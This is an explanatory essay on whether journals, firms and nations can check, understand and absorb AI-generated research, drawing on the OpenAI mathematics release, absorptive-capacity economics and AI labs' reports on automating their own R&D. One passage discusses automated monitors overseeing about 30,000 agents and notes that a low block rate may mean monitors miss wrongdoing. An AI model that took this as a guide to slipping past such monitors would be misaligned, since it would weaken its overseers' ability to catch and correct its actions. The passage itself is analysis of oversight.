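# Whether human institutions can absorb and verify AI-generated science at scale

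## What it takes to check, understand and use a scientific result

Journals, universities, funding agencies, regulators and company laboratories each help turn a scientific claim into something other people can rely on. They developed around research that people did at human speed. In AI-automated research, AI systems carry out most of the steps from idea to result while people direct or review the work. By late 2026, such systems were producing proofs, papers, code and candidate molecules faster than experts could examine them. Whether the institutions can keep up has to be asked separately for checking, understanding and using results, because any one of these could fail while the others go well.

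The clearest sign of the new scale came from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The repository also carried a warning that some of the rest "could have issues".

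OpenAI chose to publish its mathematics papers before people had verified, or even understood, all of them. It says it did so on the advice of a panel of mathematicians, according to a *Nature* report relayed by 王 (2026) in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London backed the decision, arguing that people waste their effort if they keep trying to prove a theorem that already has a proof. The panel did worry that company laboratories might get ahead of everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

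By 13 April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich had generated 1,000 economics papers, using AI agents to fetch the data, run the statistics and write the text. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) reports that papers by people scored well above the machine-written ones in the project's tournament, though the referee was also an AI model. In machine learning, a system called The AI Scientist wrote a manuscript that passed peer review at a workshop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) explains that the system's developers had decided beforehand to withdraw every such submission because the field had no settled standards for disclosing or judging fully automated work.

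### From a claim to its use

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a university team with a public grant analyses hospital records and concludes that a cheap allergy drug speeds recovery after hip surgery.

The team first uploads its manuscript to a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers before journal review. Moderators check briefly that the paper is research and in the right category. Universities, libraries and foundations cover most of the servers' costs. The upload records who claimed what and when, but does not establish whether the claim is true. Servers could be this open partly because writing a plausible paper used to take months. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this effort acted as a rough, unintended filter, and that AI has weakened it. Servers have begun to respond. In October 2025 the computer-science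 section of arXiv, the largest preprint server, started requiring survey articles to pass peer review before posting. A year later arXiv capped the number of papers an individual may submit, a decision Jones (2026) describes in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

The next step is peer review, in which a journal editor sends the paper to two or three specialists. They usually work unpaid, so their employers lose the hours they spend on it. The journal pays its own staff from subscriptions or from a fee it charges authors. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, compares the author fee to the fees credit-rating agencies collect from the firms they rate, an arrangement that worked tolerably for three decades while concern for their reputations kept the agencies careful. A favourable review usually establishes only that a few competent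 readers found no disqualifying fault in the text, because referees seldom see the hospital records or run the code.

Suppose a referee reruns a paper's analysis script and gets the published number. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim (what the author states), the artefact (the script, formal theorem or simulation that a computer runs) and the verdict (what comes out). Rerunning the script tests only whether the artefact produces the verdict. The script might still include patients whom the paper says were excluded. The claim and the artefact can also differ in mathematics. If a translator writes "prime" instead of "odd" when formalising a theorem, the proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

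If an AI agent did the analysis, the referee also needs to know how many analyses the agent tried and how it picked the one in the paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate machine-learning research, lists this selection policy among the things a reviewer should be able to inspect, along with code, logs and the points at which people stepped in.

Replication takes more work and has no regular source of funding. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, rank the possible checks, each of which supports only a limited claim. Running the supplied code shows only what outputs it produces. Repeating the analysis on substantially the same data shows whether the reported analysis can be reproduced. Only gathering new evidence can show that the finding holds in another setting. Research funders pay for some of this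 work, but scientists earn little credit for it, and Lovén judges from the record of existing schemes that the shortage is of labour, not technique.

A finding can replicate and still be false. If surgeons tend to give the allergy drug to their fitter patients, records from any country will show faster recovery among patients who took it, even if the drug does nothing. A trial that assigns the drug at random would expose the mistake. A failed replication can be just as hard to interpret, since the original team may reply that the second team ran the study badly. Lovén notes that checks are strongest for closed computational claims and weaker for claims that depend on interpretation or on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down.

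After that, no single body decides whether the finding is accepted. Other groups cite it and build on it, and a medical society may convene a panel to weigh it against rival evidence and write a guideline. Universities pay most of the people involved through their salaries. Acceptance is evidence that a result has held up when many people used it, but people can cite a paper without checking it, and marks of quality can mislead. Lovén reports that when researchers re-ran the calculations behind the articles with an open-data badge in one journal issue, only one in fourteen fully reproduced.

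A textbook author then compresses the finding into a page, and students and universities pay for the book. The textbook adds digestion rather than new evidence. Digestion is the work of explaining a correct result, connecting it to what is already known and making it usable.

Different people examine a result when it is put to use. For the allergy drug, a manufacturer or public funder pays for trials, a regulator reviews them, and hospitals or insurers pay for the pills. Using a result tests it only where failure is visible. An engineer can see at once that a bridge is sagging, but a surgeon cannot tell from a few dozen patients whether they went home a day earlier than they otherwise would have.

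Real findings skip steps or go through them out of order. Fields also differ in what they accept as a check. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that physicists rely on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, biologists on laboratory tests and observation, and medical researchers on clinical trials. In pure mathematics, a reader or a program checks the proof, and no experiment follows.

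### Three judgements in one review

A referee's report usually mixes three judgements: whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claim (validity), whether the claim is new to the field (novelty), and whether it matters, and to whom (significance). The allergy-drug paper, for example, could be valid but not new, new but wrong, or valid and new but of no interest to surgeons.

Ma argues that, of these, validity often takes the most work to judge. A specialist can form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract, one figure and a knowledge of the field. To judge validity, the specialist has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and check whether each link holds. Ma attributes much of this work to the form of the scientific paper. Authors have something like a graph in mind, in which claims depend on evidence and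 on one another, and they turn it into readable prose. Every reader who wants to check the argument must then repeat the work of rebuilding the graph. AI-written text adds another difficulty, since there may never have been a graph behind the prose.

This ranking often holds, but it can reverse. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a program can confirm every step, so checking the logic takes people almost no effort. The harder judgements are then whether the formal statement matches the theorem the author intended, and whether that theorem matters. Novelty may also become harder to judge as the literature grows, because referees will remember a smaller share of it. Ma sets aside the effort of judging novelty and significance, but grants that it rises with the number of submissions.

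### Verified, understood, used

Verification means establishing whether a claimed result is correct, by review, replication, experiment or computer check. Understanding means that people know why the result holds, well enough to explain, teach, extend and correct it. Uptake means acting on the result in policy, medicine, engineering or further research. The three usually occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

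Some of the October proofs show verification without understanding. Lean can confirm such a proof before anyone has read it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that a mathematician who then checks the proof line by line may learn that the theorem is true without learning why. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to go through more cases than a person could survey. Some colleagues doubted that this counted as a proof, but they came to accept it, partly because people had designed the strategy and could follow both it and the program.

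Understanding can come without verification. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes thinking of a theorem on the morning of a conference talk. The proof felt obvious. Bessis announced the result in an informal remark at the foot of the last slide but, having already left academia, never wrote the proof down. Heidari and Mohseni would not call this an understood finding, because they reserve the term for results that have also passed a check. Their caution is sensible because a false idea can feel just as obvious.

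People can use a scientific result for a very long time without understanding it. Doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni, who give both examples, see nothing wrong with using a treatment that trials support while researchers keep looking for the mechanism. But a surgeon who prescribes the allergy drug the day after reading the preprint has neither trials nor a known mechanism to rely on.

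An organisation may also have a correct, well-explained result and be unable to use it. Economists and management scholars call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined it for firms as the ability to recognise the value of such knowledge, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and later work extends the idea to nations. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on people's existing knowledge of related subjects, much as students who had learned one programming language picked up a second more easily. A firm's capacity also depends on whether knowledge gets from the person who spots it to the people who can use it, so a single well-read "gatekeeper" achieves little if colleagues cannot follow the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that firms acquire much of this capacity as a by-product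 of doing their own research. If so, an organisation that hands its research to AI systems might save money but lose what its staff would have learned by doing the work.

### Three feared outcomes and their tests

The worry about AI-automated research contains three claims: that there will be too little capacity to check results, that people will act on results before they are checked, and that fewer people will understand them. Each problem can occur without the others. A hospital might wait years for trials of a thousand promising drugs without harming anyone by using them too early. A ministry might build a programme on an unread preprint even if plenty of reviewers were free. The proof checker Lean could confirm every new theorem while fewer and fewer people were able to explain any of them.

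The claim about a **verification bottleneck** is that checking, and not the production of results, now limits or will soon limit how much reliable knowledge science gains. Ma's account suggests a simple inequality. Let *N* be the number of results a year that need a check, *h* the expert hours that an adequate check of one result takes, and *H* the reviewer capacity, meaning the total expert hours available. Checking keeps up as long as

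*N* × *h* ≤ *H*.

AI raises *N* but may also lower *h*, and the claim depends on which changes faster. It gains support if the share of consequential results that receive an adequate check falls as output grows, and if an extra hour of checking adds more reliable knowledge than an extra hour of producing results. It loses support if that share holds steady, or if *h* drops about as fast as *N* rises. A long queue at a journal is weak evidence by itself, because an editor may be able to reject most of the new submissions in a minute each, and many papers never matter enough to need a deep check.

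**Unsafe uptake** means acting on a result before anyone has adequately examined it. The claim is that AI will make this more common or more harmful. How much examination is adequate depends on the stakes. A chemist may test a doubtful molecule in a flask, but should not give it to a person. Evidence for the claim would be dated cases in which people acted before the result was checked, together with signs that such cases are becoming more frequent or more harmful. Evidence against it would be users waiting for checks to finish, or regulators continuing to stop unexamined results as the number of results grows. A single scandal shows that unsafe uptake can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the cases in which people waited.

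The claim about a **loss of understanding** is that people will become less able to explain, challenge and extend what science has established. Heidari and Mohseni expect the share of verified findings that anyone understands to fall if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it. They would use the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI. A falling share would support the claim but not settle it, because scientists could still understand more findings each year. Stronger evidence would be researchers losing the ability to do things without AI that their predecessors could, such as find the flaw in an argument or teach the method to a student. The claim would look weak if scientists who work with AI kept those abilities, or if research communities absorbed AI-generated results about as fast as they arrived.

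No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Counts from journals and preprint servers measure *N* and parts of *H*, but they reveal little about how reliable the papers are. Experiments that plant errors in manuscripts show how well people and AI systems find them, and so whether *h* can fall without making the checks worthless. Economic models can show the conditions under which checking becomes the limit, but not whether those conditions hold. Historical studies of firms and nations predate AI-automated research, so they apply to it only by analogy. Their main use is to test a rival to the bottleneck claim, namely that skills, equipment and organisation hold back the benefits of new knowledge even when nobody doubts that it is correct. Laboratory science and medicine show what happens when a check takes physical time that no software can remove. Checking mathematics takes almost no such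 time, which makes it a good field for studying understanding separately from correctness. Documented failures are the most direct evidence on unsafe uptake, but they are a biased sample because people write up the cases that went wrong. The most direct evidence on the loss of understanding comes from comparing what people can do on their own after working with AI and after working without it.

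## Studies of firms: prior expertise and complementary investment

Companies had more outside knowledge than they could use long before AI systems wrote papers. Economists have studied for decades why some firms profit from other people's discoveries while others ignore them. Their answers are relevant to the rival to the bottleneck claim, which is that firms lack the people, equipment or routines to use even correct results.

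### A model of learning from other people's research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm's own research and development (R&D) builds its absorptive capacity as well as producing new information. Economists had traditionally treated knowledge as expensive to produce and nearly free to copy. On that view, R&D yields only new information, and a firm will do less of it if rivals can use the findings.

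They wrote the new knowledge that a firm gains in a given period, *z*, as

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*).

*M* is the firm's own R&D and *R* is the R&D of all its rivals. A fraction *θ* of the rivals' findings leaks out, for instance through patents or engineers who change jobs. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The terms in brackets add up to everything the firm could learn from others. The firm's absorptive capacity, *γ*, is the share of this knowledge that it actually absorbs, from 0 to 1.

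The important assumption is that *γ* rises with *M*. A chemist who has worked on polymers for ten years can tell which of this month's papers matter and can guess what their authors left out. A firm that never employed such a chemist gets less from the same papers.

The share of outside knowledge a firm absorbs, *γ*, also depends on how hard that knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder when the knowledge is complex, is not tailored to the firm's needs, builds on earlier findings, and is mostly unwritten. They added that the faster a field produces findings, the larger the staff a firm needs to keep up. In their model, greater difficulty lowers *γ* but makes each additional unit of the firm's own R&D more useful for learning.

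An example with invented numbers shows what this could mean when AI multiplies the supply of results. Suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm with a small laboratory spends 10 units on R&D and absorbs 10% of the pool, while a firm with a large one spends 30 and absorbs 25%. A third firm has no laboratory and absorbs nothing. The pool then grows tenfold.

| Firm | Pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000, no harder to learn | Pool of 1,000, harder to learn |
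|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small laboratory | 10 + 10% of 100 = 20 | 10 + 10% of 1,000 = 110 | 10 + 2% of 1,000 = 30 |
| Large laboratory | 30 + 25% of 100 = 55 | 30 + 25% of 1,000 = 280 | 30 + 20% of 1,000 = 230 |

Both laboratories gain a lot from a tenfold increase in results if the new results are as easy to learn from as the old ones. If the new results are harder to learn from, the small laboratory gains very little and the gap between the two widens.

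The same equation explains how much R&D a firm will choose to do. An extra unit of R&D adds

1 + *γ*′(*θR* + *T*)

units to the firm's knowledge, where *γ*′ is the resulting rise in the share it absorbs. Going from the small laboratory to the large one raises *γ* by 0.15 for 20 units of R&D, so *γ*′ averages 0.0075. Each extra unit of R&D then adds 1.75 units to the firm's knowledge when the pool is 100, and 8.5 units when the pool is 1,000 and no harder to learn. One unit of each total is the firm's own finding, and the rest comes from the pool. More outside knowledge makes in-house research more valuable.

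But the firm's own findings also leak, and rivals absorb some of them. When *θ* is higher and more findings leak across the industry, a firm can therefore learn more from its rivals but also loses more to them. Earlier economists had considered only the loss. Cohen and Levinthal showed that the incentive to learn can outweigh it, especially where learning is difficult and a rival's progress does the firm little harm.

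Leahy and Neary (2007) point out in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* that the absorbed share in the model depends on the firm's own R&D but not on how much research everyone else is doing. This weakness matters a great deal for AI. Five chemists would presumably absorb a smaller share of 1,000 papers than of 100, but the equation reflects this only if someone lowers *γ* by hand, as in the last column of the table. Leahy and Neary also reject the assumption that greater difficulty always makes a firm's own R&D more useful for learning. In their version, R&D improves a firm's ability to learn only when absorption is neither effortless nor impossible.

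The equation has no term for checking either, and it treats every unit in the pool as correct. If a third of the pool were wrong, a firm would also need expertise to avoid the bad results, so the model may understate the value of expertise.

### Evidence from American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe how much firms learned, so they looked at how much firms spent on R&D. If R&D builds a valuable ability to learn, firms should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb.

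They used Federal Trade Commission records of R&D and sales from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units that belonged to 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They wanted to explain company-funded R&D as a percentage of sales. The explanatory data came mostly from a survey in which R&D managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their industry. The managers also rated the importance of sources such as universities and suppliers, and how well firms could protect their inventions from imitators.

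The survey did not measure how hard it is for firms to learn from each science, so Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences, such as physics and chemistry, are harder to learn from than applied ones, such as metallurgy, because basic researchers seldom have a manufacturer's problems in mind. If so, firms should do more R&D when a basic science is relevant to them than when an applied one is.

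R&D spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences than with that of applied sciences. In one of the main regressions, each extra point of relevance went with spending that was higher by 0.189% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.080% of sales for an applied one. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level under all three estimation methods. Computer science was an exception, since it was classed as applied but its results were closer to those of a basic science. The researchers suggested that this was because the field had moved so fast, which would fit their idea that a quick pace raises the cost of keeping up.

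The results for sources of knowledge supported the same conclusion. University research, which is the least tailored to a firm's needs, had the largest estimated effect on R&D, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, R&D even seemed to rise as more knowledge leaked to rivals, but this result was not quite statistically significant when the analysis accounted for the many units that did no R&D.

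This evidence is indirect because the regressions show that firms spent money as if learning mattered, not that the spending helped them learn. Industries that depend on basic science may do more R&D because discoveries there lead to more profitable products. The data also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a firm that expanded its laboratory later got more out of other people's work.

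R&D spending is also a rough proxy for absorptive capacity. It combines the cost of building prototypes with the cost of the time chemists spend reading the literature, and it omits what a firm learns on the factory floor or through training courses. Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, adds that firms build absorptive capacity through their connections to outside scientists. With AI-automated research, the proxy could fail completely, because a company that spends $100 million on computing for research agents will report more R&D whether or not anyone on its staff has learned anything.

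Some later studies come closer to measuring absorption itself. Leahy and Neary single out one by Katharine Wakelin as perhaps the most persuasive. Wakelin used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure the R&D spilling over to them. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to the spillovers. Another study that Leahy and Neary list found that local firms gained most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was small, as one would expect if learning requires prior knowledge.

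### What happened when companies cut back on science

Large corporations' retreat from scientific research offers a rough test of whether companies need in-house research to use outside science. If they do, those that gave it up should have suffered. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. The value attributable to a firm's scientific research also fell, while the value attributable to its patents held steady. Science remained useful for invention, but companies were less willing to pay to do it themselves.

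This seems to conflict with the idea that firms need their own science. One possible explanation is that companies can acquire discoveries that others have already absorbed, by buying a start-up or licensing a university's patent. Another is that the leakage of research to rivals discouraged firms from doing it more often than Cohen and Levinthal's results for chemicals and electrical equipment suggest. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer examined about 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. They found that firms did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did.

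In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues asked how established companies respond when universities and public laboratories produce more science. Because governments and companies both invest in promising fields, a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used changes in US federal agencies' research budgets that resulted from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees overseeing them. Firms differed in how heavily their fields depended on the affected agencies.

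"The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D" separates public science into abstract knowledge, trained PhD scientists and inventions. Established firms responded little or not at all to an increase in abstract knowledge alone. Trained scientists helped firms innovate, but university inventions tended to replace the firms' own and reduced their demand for internal research.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether large numbers of AI-written papers would change what companies do. It suggests that papers alone would change little, at least in large established firms, and that knowledge gets into companies mainly when people bring it with them or when someone has already turned it into an invention. AI might produce such inventions, and a company would have much less work to do to use a working manufacturing process than to use a paper about a reaction. The study also measured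 responses to science that people had to read for themselves, so it can't show what would happen if every engineer had an AI system to read it for them.

### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

A firm that understands a new result may still have to rebuild a production line, retrain staff, clean up its data and change who makes which decisions. Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why this investment can make a valuable technology look useless for years.

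Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 machines a year. The managers adopt an AI system for planning production, and ten of the workers spend the first year reorganising the data and writing new procedures. The factory makes only 90 machines that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers have also produced a better-organised factory, which will be useful for years, like a new machine tool, yet does not appear in the accounts as output.

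Later all 100 workers return to production and make 115 machines, so measured productivity is 15% above its starting level. This time the measure overstates productivity, because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier reorganisation, which nobody recorded as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

In growth terms, the error at any time is approximately

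(*k* × growth of the unrecorded capital) − (*i* × growth of the unrecorded investment),

where *k* and *i* are weights for how large each is relative to the economy. Early on, investment grows fast while the stock of capital is still small, so the official figures understate productivity growth. Once the stock is large and investment has levelled off, they overstate it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market valuations to infer how much unrecorded capital accompanied R&D, software and computer hardware in the United States. After correcting for it, they estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure, with software accounting for much of the effect. The estimate depends on investors having valued those assets roughly correctly. A dip in productivity also does not prove that a J-curve has begun, since a bad technology would cause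 one too.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the dip directly in US Census Bureau surveys covering tens of thousands of manufacturing firms in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI for business functions had short-run productivity losses of 1.33 percentage points. The estimated loss grew to around 60 percentage points after the researchers corrected for the fact that firms expecting large benefits are more likely to adopt AI. A loss that large is hard to believe for a typical factory, and the estimate depends heavily on the correction, so the negative direction is more believable than the exact figure.

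Older firms struggled most. After adopting AI, they made less use of structured management practices, such as monitoring performance targets, and this accounted for nearly a third of their losses. Earlier adopters showed stronger growth over time, which fits the upward part of the J-curve. The industrial AI of those years was much weaker than the systems of 2026 and did different work, so the study is better evidence about the losses from reorganising a factory than about what current AI can do for it.

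A similar dip could occur in research. A drug company might double its supply of correct findings and see no benefit for several years while it builds laboratories and retrains chemists. Hiring more reviewers would not help, although the delay would look like a verification bottleneck to outsiders.

More ideas may not raise overall growth, even after individual firms have adapted. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US economic policy think tank EIG, describes a study by Teresa Fort and co-authors that followed US employers outside farming for more than four decades. The study found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of R&D as before, and that firms with more ideas still grew faster. Growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms, whatever their ideas. The study does not identify those trends, but EIG suggests slower diffusion from leading firms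 to the rest, an ageing population and regulation as possible causes. If slower diffusion is the cause, AI could give leading firms many more ideas while most of the economy gained little from them.

### Companies that are automating their own research

AI companies are the best place to see what happens when machines do a large part of a firm's research. They employ many experts and have reorganised much of their work around AI, so they have both the prior expertise and the complementary investment that a firm needs, according to the older studies. They also measure the results themselves, and usually only they can.

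Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work, as 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic assessed.

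About 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were working at the same time in August. No staff could watch that many, so the company also relies on automated monitors, which blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. 杨 notes that this figure is not an error rate. A low block rate could mean that the agents seldom did anything wrong or that the monitors seldom detected it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That figure measures how long agents ran and gives little indication of how much they achieved. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four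 to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases.

In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. By then, agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. Someone at OpenAI has to know which tasks agents do well, and that knowledge is a form of prior expertise.

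Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026).

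The companies' figures show activity growing much faster than progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Some of the extra code may be worth little, and some may be waiting for other things, such as computing power or a decision about what to try next. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. None of this establishes that checking is the bottleneck, although review is certainly one of the jobs people have kept.

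These numbers need more caution than official statistics. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work partly from ratings by its own models. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks were also harder, the reported success rates are too high. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in 2026, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so AI agents cannot account for the whole increase. Both companies have commercial reasons to look advanced and may also have reasons to look careful.

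Outside evaluation has helped only partly. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that both METR and Anthropic's researchers found uncertain.

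### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

The main objection to applying the older studies to AI is that AI may remove the need for prior knowledge. A small tile manufacturer with no chemists could ask an AI system to find a paper on a new glaze, explain the chemistry in plain language and turn the paper into a recipe. In the example above, the firm without a laboratory would gain 100 units if such help let it absorb even 10% of the pool of 1,000. That is almost twice what the large laboratory had before the pool grew.

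Cohen and Levinthal said that if a firm could assimilate outside knowledge without specialised expertise, its own R&D would have no effect on its absorptive capacity. They also expected innovations built fully into equipment to spread faster than those that require expertise from the user. In this respect, an AI system that provides a finished recipe is more like equipment than like a journal.

Some evidence suggests that AI already replaces expert help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. AI systems have also become good at rerunning published analyses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a system must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose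 from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A company without a statistician could now use AI to run this check, though a successful rerun does not show that the paper's conclusion is right.

AI also weakens Cohen and Levinthal's case against relying on a few well-read gatekeepers. A human gatekeeper has limited time and explains a paper once, perhaps badly. An AI system can explain the same paper separately to the chemist, the kiln operator and the accountant, and answer their follow-up questions at any hour.

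The harder problem is knowing what to ask about. A tile manufacturer that has never heard of a class of glazes will not ask about them, and may not see the point if someone else brings them up. Cohen and Levinthal noticed that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see that it should build more. When calculators went electronic, some established manufacturers left the industry. An AI agent could search on the firm's behalf without being asked, but it would find many promising developments, and someone would still have to choose among them.

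Firms with little expertise may not build more of it when outside knowledge grows. The simple model implies that learning becomes more worthwhile as the pool of outside knowledge grows, but Aghion and Jaravel, writing mainly about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, warn that this may fail when absorptive capacity is very low. Someone who understands almost nothing in a library of 1,000 books has little reason to study harder when it acquires 9,000 more. AI could help such firms start learning by making the first steps easier. It could also make it easier for them to go without expertise, if they get by on AI's explanations and never hire anyone who could tell when one is wrong.

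How much people benefit from AI seems to depend on their prior knowledge. In its research on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's input. This could mean that novices get worse help, or equally that they get explanations they can understand, which is what the tile manufacturer wants. The correlation does not show which is true. Claude was also less successful on tasks that would take a person longer, which are the tasks an inexperienced firm would be least able to take over.

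The most direct study of the question so far is Pedota's, in *Minds and machines*, which reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts in eight firms built around AI. AI can widen a firm's search, bring together scattered information and help spread it among departments. But Pedota finds that to get these benefits, a firm needs to know how to choose, adjust and interpret AI systems, and it needs good data of its own, which it can only accumulate over time. AI has thus partly replaced one kind of prior knowledge with another. General-purpose chatbots and agents have probably made the technical part easier since many of the reviewed studies came out. Lack of data is a more lasting problem, since an AI system cannot learn from production failures that a firm never recorded.

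Interviews at eight firms cannot measure how strong these effects are. All eight firms also had experience with AI, so they cannot show how much an inexperienced firm would gain. Neither can the AI companies, whose researchers could probably have done much of the agents' work themselves and know what a bad result looks like. A better test would give capable AI systems to a random selection of firms, some with specialists in a field and some without, and record which new findings each firm used, how many of those worked, and how many bad findings it rejected.

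On present evidence, AI is most likely to replace expertise in finding, explaining and rerunning published work, and less likely to replace knowledge that exists only inside the firm. The tile manufacturer's AI system may explain the new glaze better than any chemist the firm could afford, but it can't account for the back of the old kiln running forty degrees hot unless the kiln operator reports it or the firm pays for sensors.

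## Studies of nations: how long new knowledge took to spread

Steamships were a proven technology by 1900, yet some countries had hardly any for decades afterwards. Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given place the diffusion lag. Long lags for proven technologies suggest that a lack of skills, equipment or organisation can delay adoption even when no one still needs to check that the technology works.

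### Inferring a lag from an adoption curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Historians seldom know exactly when a country adopted a technology. They have yearly totals, such as the tonnage of a merchant fleet or the number of telephones, and these records often begin long after the first ship or telephone arrived. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the adoption date from the shape of the curve. Their model treats a technology as a growing set of versions. When a country has only a few versions of the steamship, each new one makes its fleet much more useful, so use grows fast. After a century of improvements, another version adds little, and growth settles to a steady rate.

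Without the adjustments for national income, the curve is

ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*),

where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The constant *a* reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, *b* is the long-run growth rate, and *c* is the strength of the early burst of growth. Use therefore grows at a rate of

*b* + *c*/(*t* − *T*).

Suppose that *c* is 1 and that one country's fleet is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the long-run rate in 1950. Then 1/(1950 − *T*) is 0.10, which puts adoption in 1940. If a second country's fleet is growing only 2 points faster than the long-run rate, adoption there was in 1900. Fleet size affects only *a*, so it doesn't change these dates.

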